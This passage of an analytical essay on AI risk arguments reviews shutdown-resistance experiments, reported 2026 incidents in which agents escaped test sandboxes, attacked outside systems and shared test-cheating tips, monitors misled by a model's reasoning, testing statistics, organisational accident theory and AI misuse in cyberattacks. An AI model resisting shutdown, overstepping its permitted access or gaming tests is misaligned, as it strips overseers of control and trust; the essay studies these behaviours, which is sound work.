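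Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The system learns to pursue something that merely correlated with the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it when that correlation no longer holds. For example, the agent that collected keys and ignored chests had trained in environments where keys were scarce, so picking up every key had always led to reward.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, classifies OpenAI's incident as goal misgeneralisation because the model focused so heavily on one narrow objective. METR's findings fit reward misspecification at least as well. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and in an impossible task they could only get one by cheating. But nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company rewarded in training.

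Anthropic knows how it trained its own models and still found no single root cause. It saw some biased reasoning in training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the training didn't directly encourage it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. The engineering argument doesn't depend on knowing the cause, since a carmaker can establish that its brakes fail before it knows why. But developers who don't know the cause can't easily tell whether they have fixed the problem or only the examples they tested.

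### When people tell a model to stop

Overstepping a task is less worrying if people can always turn the system off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the most comprehensive test of this, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

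The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to treat the shutdown as anything but an interruption. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

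Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, eliminated the remaining resistance to shutdown in the three leading models they tested by explaining that the way to shut down was to request the next problem. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also worked. If the models had been trying to survive, being told this should have made them resist more. The result suggests that the models were confused about which instruction mattered most.

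Thorstad adds that a single study of a single task in which nobody could get hurt is weak evidence for claims about catastrophe, and that most of the trouble came from one of the thirteen models. His criticism is fair, and the models involved are no longer among the most advanced. The incidents of 2026 are harder to blame on unclear instructions. Mythos 5 attacked in 12% of runs despite the clear warning "DO NOT ATTACK", although the warning was in a summary of its progress rather than in the user's instructions. IST describes another internal OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a way out of its sealed-off test environment to publish its results, despite an explicit instruction to post them only on the company's Slack.

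Clear instructions seem to prevent most of this behaviour, but not all of it. For the loss-of-control claim, it matters more that people could stop the systems once they noticed the behaviour. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert.

### What a clean test record proves

Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment this severe. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic has since added one. But nobody can anticipate every such situation, and developers can learn only so much even about the ones they test.

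Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n clean runs rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

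A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To show that a model fails less than once in ten million runs, a tester needs 30 million runs without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47 million. If each run took ten hours, as the shortest of Anthropic's seven did, 30 million runs would take about 34,000 years of computer time.

This is frequentist reasoning, and it gives no probability that the model is safe. A Bayesian who, like Laplace, starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets almost exactly the same bound.

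A service that handled 100 million runs a day would fail ten times daily even if only one run in ten million failed. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can do. It is far higher for an assistant that drafts letters than for one that controls a power station.

The test runs also have to resemble the runs in use, which may be harder to achieve than doing enough of them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to act harmfully in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's replication, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of the UK AISI team's simulated challenges. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Runs in use are also not always independent. On OpenAI's message board, hundreds of agents adopted one agent's method within hours, which testing agents separately would not have revealed.

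Nobody tests a surgeon 30 million times either, but people have long experience of how surgeons behave, and one surgeon's bad habit doesn't appear in every hospital at once. Aircraft are a closer comparison. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Instead of flying an aircraft for three billion hours to prove this, engineers calculate the rate from parts they understand and backups that fail independently. AI developers can't yet do the same, because they understand too little of what happens inside a model. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak evidence about whether the model's stated beliefs matched its internal state.

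The incidents show that testing misses some failures. By the rule of three, more testing of the same kind won't be enough to rule out rare ones. These limits don't mean that a model with a clean record is dangerous.

### Misaligned models, weak security or strange conditions

People who accept the facts of these incidents still disagree about what went wrong. Many AI safety researchers blame the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last such warning. Many security specialists blame the companies, which connected hacking agents to the internet by mistake or failed to watch them. Others point to the conditions, since the developers had told the models to attack something, switched off the usual filters and, in many cases, set a task with no permitted solution.

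Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended, which is good evidence for blaming security. But a security hole doesn't explain why a model goes through it. According to IST, OpenAI disclosed that the weakness in its test environment wasn't new, and that earlier models, unlike the newer ones, had given up when they ran into the same obstacle.

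The conditions also mattered. IST lists three that all the incidents shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their findings come only from cybersecurity challenges. These figures are of very little use for estimating how often a customer's coding assistant will attack a stranger.

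The conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, though. Impossible tasks may push models towards forbidden solutions, but UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic has also seen biased reasoning outside cybersecurity. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. These conditions are unusual for the public, but developers regularly run models without the usual filters, often before anyone knows what a new model can do.

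A fire may need both a spark and a badly stored drum of solvent, and removing either would have prevented it. The models' behavior can likewise have more than one cause, and the engineering argument works whichever one a reader emphasizes. Someone who blames security or test conditions can still accept that the models did things their makers would forbid, but will have a different idea of which methods need to improve.

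The argument reaches further if the misalignment reading is right. Better containment would protect the public from a model that misbehaves only in faulty test environments. But a model that tends to reason its way past warnings whenever a task is hard will take that tendency into whatever work people give it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no sign that any of its models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI considers the problem important beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

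### The case for control over alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics who thought AI extinction had no usable probability, have since written about these incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They look for a middle ground between security specialists and safety researchers. They agree with the specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that the incidents are mainly a security problem. They also agree with the safety researchers that preventing further incidents is urgent and will take both research and new policy.

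Their remedy is AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but may fail against more capable agents. They want funding for research into better methods, for turning existing research into usable tools, and for changes inside companies to make sure people use those tools. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do and use corporate governance standards to slow the race at the frontier. They would put extra effort into control before alignment.

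Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each one. Cyberattacks are now an urgent danger, because agents can carry them out on their own and may soon do so widely. They aren't sure that attackers will gain a lasting advantage over defenders, but they think the evidence is strong enough to act on. They recommend similar investment in defenses against biological and military risks.

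They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They underestimated how uneven AI progress is, and so how fast it could move in a single field such as cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support their view that danger will grow gradually enough for people to respond. Rogue agents came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

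That last point is only partly convincing, because people can respond to early failures only if somebody finds them. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, although the model had done nothing to conceal it. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but it is an AI company with AI-based defences. The organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

Although Kapoor and Narayanan are known as sceptics, they agree with defenders of the engineering argument that agents misbehave, that growing capability makes this more dangerous, and that better methods are needed. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability, given the right investment and policies. Someone can share their optimism and still accept the argument's conclusion, which is only about what to expect if methods don't improve.

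The arithmetic of testing supports their preference for control. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses one case in 1,000. If the two fail independently, misbehaviour gets through only once in ten million runs. A tester could establish the model's rate with about 30,000 clean runs, and the monitor's with about 3,000 attempts at misbehaviour, all of them caught. Establishing the same combined rate for a model without a monitor would take about 30 million clean runs.

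The calculation fails if whatever misleads the model also misleads the monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Control therefore depends partly on alignment, at least when it relies on reading what a model writes. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, but the company tested them on incidents it already knew about.

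## The organisational argument: accidents, competition and weak checks

Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, the next question is why OpenAI wasn't using them. Sociologists have studied similar cases for decades, asking why skilled, well-meaning people fail to prevent accidents at nuclear plants and on spacecraft and warships, and why a few organisations seem to succeed. Their work supports an argument for AI risk that a reader can assess without deciding how any model reasons or what goals it has.

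### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A pump that fed water to the cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after a test two days earlier. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

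None of these faults was very serious alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow blamed two properties of the plant for turning them into a disaster. One was interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. The other was tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next faster than people can respond. He argued that a system with both properties will have some accidents that no design can prevent. He called them "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

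Perrow sorted technologies and organisations by these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable interactions | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research companies | Nuclear plants, space missions |

Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

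An AI laboratory is a research company, where experiments can go wrong in surprising ways but still leave people time to stop them. Agents with access to live networks may be closer to a nuclear plant. The incidents of 2026 show the complexity. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages through Artifactory, a software package store that nobody had intended them to use for communication. The coupling was looser than in a nuclear plant. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package did reach 15 outside systems in about an hour, but the agents that UK AISI was testing acted against outsiders over about three days, from July 25 to 28, so people had time to intervene but didn't know they needed to.

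Perrow's theory therefore doesn't show that these incidents were unavoidable. It would apply better if agents ran payment systems or power grids, where a fault could spread before anyone checked.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected that nobody can measure complexity or coupling well enough to say in advance which systems are in danger. He also thought Three Mile Island had more ordinary causes. The same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and an engineer's warning about it never reached the operators. Perrow himself didn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, and blamed them on managers who hadn't tried hard enough.

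### How NASA got used to a warning sign

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint were too cold to work. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that gas was reaching the O-rings.

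In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how they came to accept this. The designers had assumed that gas would never touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eaten into one. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and declared the risk acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers found their data unconvincing, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them.

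Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a group gradually comes to treat a sign of trouble as normal. Pressure to launch influenced what everyone considered an acceptable risk, so nobody had to gamble knowingly with the crew's lives. NASA later got used to foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

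UK AISI's account of its own mistake is similar. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Instead, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI sells no models and has no rival to beat, so this kind of mistake can happen without commercial pressure.

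OpenAI had more direct warnings. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company saw models leaving their sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

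This looks like the normalisation of deviance, but nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say so. Vaughan had interviews and thousands of pages of NASA's records, so she could show how engineers had reasoned at each step. OpenAI's staff may have judged the warnings acceptable, or the people who saw them may never have told the people who could act. Warnings are also easier to recognise after an accident, when people have forgotten the ones that weren't followed by one.

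### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews with many sailors barely out of their teens launch and land jets among fuel and explosives. The researchers found that leaders put safety ahead of output, that several people checked each critical step, and that even junior sailors could halt a landing. People also reported their own mistakes. When one sailor said he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in, the crew sent planes already in the air to land ashore until the tool was found. The sailor received a commendation the next day.

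The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. None of the weapons had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow. He also worried that extra checks can make people careless, since each person expects somebody else to catch the error.

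AI developers meet some of the Berkeley group's conditions. They have plenty of money and skilled staff, and UK AISI's team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But carrier crews work with slowly changing machines that they understand, while AI companies release new models every few months and often can't explain what the models do.

They also had fewer independent safeguards. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cybersecurity tests had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models from reaching the internet.

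### Why companies might spend too little on safety

Competition gives a further reason to expect accidents, and the argument can be set out as follows:

- Premise: organisations under competitive pressure build the most powerful AI.
- Premise: such organisations predictably put less time and money into safety than the danger warrants.
- Premise: outside checks are too weak to make up the difference.
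- Conclusion: failures that people could have prevented will happen.

How bad those failures are depends on what the AI can do. If AI keeps gaining abilities and access to important systems, as the engineering argument assumes, this argument also supports the serious-harm claim. It leaves open whether people could correct the failures afterwards, so it needs further premises to support the loss-of-control claim.

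The standard economic explanation for the second premise is that a company doesn't pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose that thorough testing costs $50 million per release, and that without it one release in ten causes an accident that does $1 billion of damage. Over 100 releases, testing costs $5 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage. But if the company pays for only a fifth of the damage, the accidents cost it $2 billion, so it saves $3 billion by not testing. The figures are invented, but the calculation uses the frequency of accidents over many releases, so it doesn't require a credence about a unique event.

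Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops to test may lose its lead. Every company might be willing to spend another month on testing if its rivals did the same, but unwilling to do it alone.

Some direct evidence of this pressure comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report from September. According to the report, two employees emailed executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

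Anthropic gives similar evidence about itself. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks its models practise on, faster than it could check them. Some could be solved by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

These lapses may have affected the models' behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its checks had found to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The version from before this training and several public models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to its real incidents. If so, poor quality control inside a company can help cause the misbehaviour that the engineering argument starts from.

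Anthropic also slowed its own work for the sake of safety. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A company that cared only about speed wouldn't have done this. But Anthropic overlooked the tests that outside partners ran, where its July incidents happened.

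In these examples, work went ahead while known problems remained unresolved, as we would expect if the second premise is true. The examples can't show how much spending on safety would be enough. The lapse at UK AISI and those at NASA suggest that removing competition would not remove the danger.

### What companies disclosed, and when

In July Anthropic blamed its incidents on a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. In September Anthropic decided that the models were also at fault. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and that it had limited its first analysis to publish quickly. Its staff had discovered the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator, so outside scrutiny was useful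 even before METR had reported anything.

OpenAI was much slower to disclose one of its incidents. For about two months, its agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to swap tips for cheating on tests. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer.

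No US law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. KQED, a California broadcaster, found that the state's new law on advanced AI didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack either. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. It isn't clear that the deadlines applied, because the accompanying code of practice covers security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of posts on an old wiki don't fit neatly into either category (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

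Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer.

### How much an invited inspector can show

With few laws in place, outside checks depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI, for example, set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, which gives it some protection against this pressure, but it can't compel anyone to hand over records, as plane crash investigators usually can.

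METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of what an outside assessor can obtain with a company's consent. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Between August and October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, though METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa's summary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

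Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to say where missing evidence mattered.

The access still mattered, because Anthropic's private and public statements differed. Brinsa recounts that the company's public risk report in August said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company conceded that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning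 threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said that the same section of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic has not always used its power to remove material. It could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it made no redactions. A company that publishes criticism of itself deserves some credit, but the check would be stronger if it didn't depend on the company's permission.

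### When the team members are AI agents

AI companies increasingly give work to groups of AI agents, and these groups can show some of the weaknesses of human organisations. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

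Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for something similar in Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

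The agents could not meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost per patient to $1,445, even if the program never treated anyone by mistake. The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

Teams generally left more patients untreated than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two less capable models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will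 behave well in a team, or that more capable models will solve the problem.

The researchers then had another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to about four points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. This is only a correlation, but an experiment supports it. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the teams' scores by about 26 points.

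Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, as Sagan might have predicted. The best remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the whole system had to do to be safe.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in the news task, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and they used the single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital might strike a different balance. Still, the study gives companies a reason to test teams of agents as teams. Anthropic says its earlier methods of monitoring access are no longer adequate for its own use of agents.

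### Correction, liability and slower rivals

Much of the evidence for the organisational argument comes from the organisations themselves, and a sceptic can reasonably see this as a sign that correction is working. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI published a technical report a month later. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of worrying behaviour. UK AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic requires its testing partners to check that a test environment is sealed and that the task has a solution.

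Airlines compete fiercely and are very safe, partly because they learned from accidents in this way. But the law requires airlines to report accidents and requires independent investigators to explain them. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and it followed an incident that the company had not disclosed. Still, the objection shows that the third premise could soon become false. If reporting becomes compulsory and investigators gain legal powers, anyone making the argument will have to re-examine the evidence.

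Liability could change the second premise. In the invented example above, a company that had to pay for all the damage would lose $5 billion by not testing, instead of saving $3 billion. Marcus thinks the ignored warnings would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He compares them to the Ford Pinto scandal, which involved a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. But victims can't sue over a break-in they never noticed, and a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Technical standards would help with both problems, because an inspector can enforce them before anybody gets hurt.

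Others accept the argument but still oppose slowing down, because if the most careful developer pauses, a less careful one may take the lead and the world may end up with worse AI. This could well be true, but it is an objection to one company pausing alone. It also assumes that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, as the argument's second premise suggests. Anthropic wants a lawful way to slow the whole industry that outsiders can verify. To verify a slowdown, outsiders would probably need some of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

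## The historical argument: new power in human hands

Even an AI company that never had an accident would give its customers abilities that nobody had before. A historical argument for AI risk is based on that fact and on what people have done with new power in the past. The simplest version is *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), in which the independent researcher Alex Flint tried to assume as little as possible about AI itself.

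### Flint's argument

1. Every system that has real power today, such as a court, a bank or a government, needs people as working parts.
2. AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that don't need them.
3. People usually end up using a new source of power once they can, so they will probably use this one.
4. They will be able to improve such systems at every level.
5. Human power will therefore grow quickly, over years or decades.
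6. Quick gains in human power have increased the danger to humanity's survival before, so by default people should expect this one to do the same.

Step 4 is the least obvious. People have improved aeroplanes, saucepans and phones by trial and error, but they can't tinker with human minds in the same way. A court can buy better software, but its judges have much the same brains as Roman judges. If every part of a system is a machine, engineers can keep improving all of it.

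Flint takes no position on whether AI will be an agent or have goals, whether there will be one powerful system or many, or how fast AI will take off. His argument would also apply to computer copies of human minds. He doesn't claim that people will lose power. They might keep their new power forever, for decades, or only for minutes before a self-improving machine takes it. He thinks the period in which they gain it quickly, which occurs in every case, is enough reason to worry.

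The argument does not require AI to be completely independent of people. One objection is that people still have to maintain the data centres and power stations, and Flint himself counts Google's search engine as dependent on people for this reason. But a machine that replaces half the people in a system already gives engineers much more to improve, and whoever runs the system gains power long before it can run without people.

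Flint also thought the world was not being careful. In 2021 companies were deploying machine learning about as fast as supply and demand allowed. If countries had built nuclear weapons as fast as the market allowed, nobody would assume that pace was the wisest. Later US restrictions on exports of advanced chips don't answer this argument, even though they mean the pace is no longer purely commercial. Governments often restrict exports to keep a lead over rivals, and Flint had already allowed that haphazard regulation might slow things down without anyone having chosen a safe speed.

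### A trend or a mechanism

As Flint words it, step 6 is an outside view. He appeals to a "ten thousand year trendline" in which the risk to humanity rises with human power. The trendline is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the risk was flat for nearly all of that time. Farming, iron, printing and steam made people much more powerful without giving anyone a means of ending civilisation. The risk rose in the twentieth century, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Some gains in power have also made people safer. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Whether power usually brings danger depends on which gains are counted, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class.

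A historical event can be useful as evidence even if we don't know how often such events happen. In 1666 fire destroyed most of the City of London, spreading between timber houses in narrow streets during a strong wind. People in a town that has never burned can check their own houses and streets for the same conditions, without knowing what fraction of towns burn down.

On this reading, Flint's history describes a mechanism. A new power increases the damage a single decision can do. Rules and safeguards come later, because people learn which ones they need by making mistakes. This is tolerable while the mistakes are small, but dangerous when one mistake can kill millions. The argument requires evidence that the mechanism operated in a real case and that its conditions hold for AI, but it doesn't depend on how many past technologies turned out well.

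*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from a mechanism, which is that rapid change is hard to steer, particularly when powerful groups want different things and the technology is new. That seems right. But many sceptics deny the other premise, that AI will probably bring more change in a short time than our species has ever seen. Even if they granted it, the argument would show only that things could go very badly.

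### What happened with nuclear weapons

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Safeguards came more slowly. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests dates from 1963. Both before and after it, a few people had to make decisions that nobody had much experience with.

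| Date | What happened | What prevented an attack |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 1962 | US ships dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, whose captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo | Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly talked him out of it |
| November 9, 1979 | A training exercise running on live computers made a huge Soviet attack appear on US warning screens | Radar and satellites showed no missiles |
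| September 26, 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm |
| January 25, 1995 | Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible US missile, and President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase | The rocket flew away from Russia |

These incidents illustrate the mechanism. A new weapon had left a handful of people with minutes to act on bad information, and it took years of errors to find out which checks they needed. The incidents don't show how likely nuclear war was. The submarine story rests largely on what crew members recalled decades later, and Petrov's superiors might have dismissed the alarm even if he had passed it on.

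People did gain some control over nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, partly because most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The number of warheads has also fallen, to about 12,000. But this control is incomplete and can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

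Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison for AI. In *AGI is not a milestone* they point out that an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and its effects are immediate. They expect no such moment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) they add that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent of uranium. Its core techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months.

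Narayanan and Kapoor's points make a sudden, bomb-like catastrophe less likely than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. But if they are right, governments will also find AI harder to keep out of people's hands, since the nuclear treaties worked as well as they did partly because bombs require uranium.

### People who misuse AI

The historical argument no longer depends on future systems, because people already use AI to harm others. The person using the AI supplies the goal, so the argument requires no assumptions about what an AI would want.

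The clearest evidence concerns computer crime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it described a larger campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and directed it to attack about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders have had to take much of this on trust.

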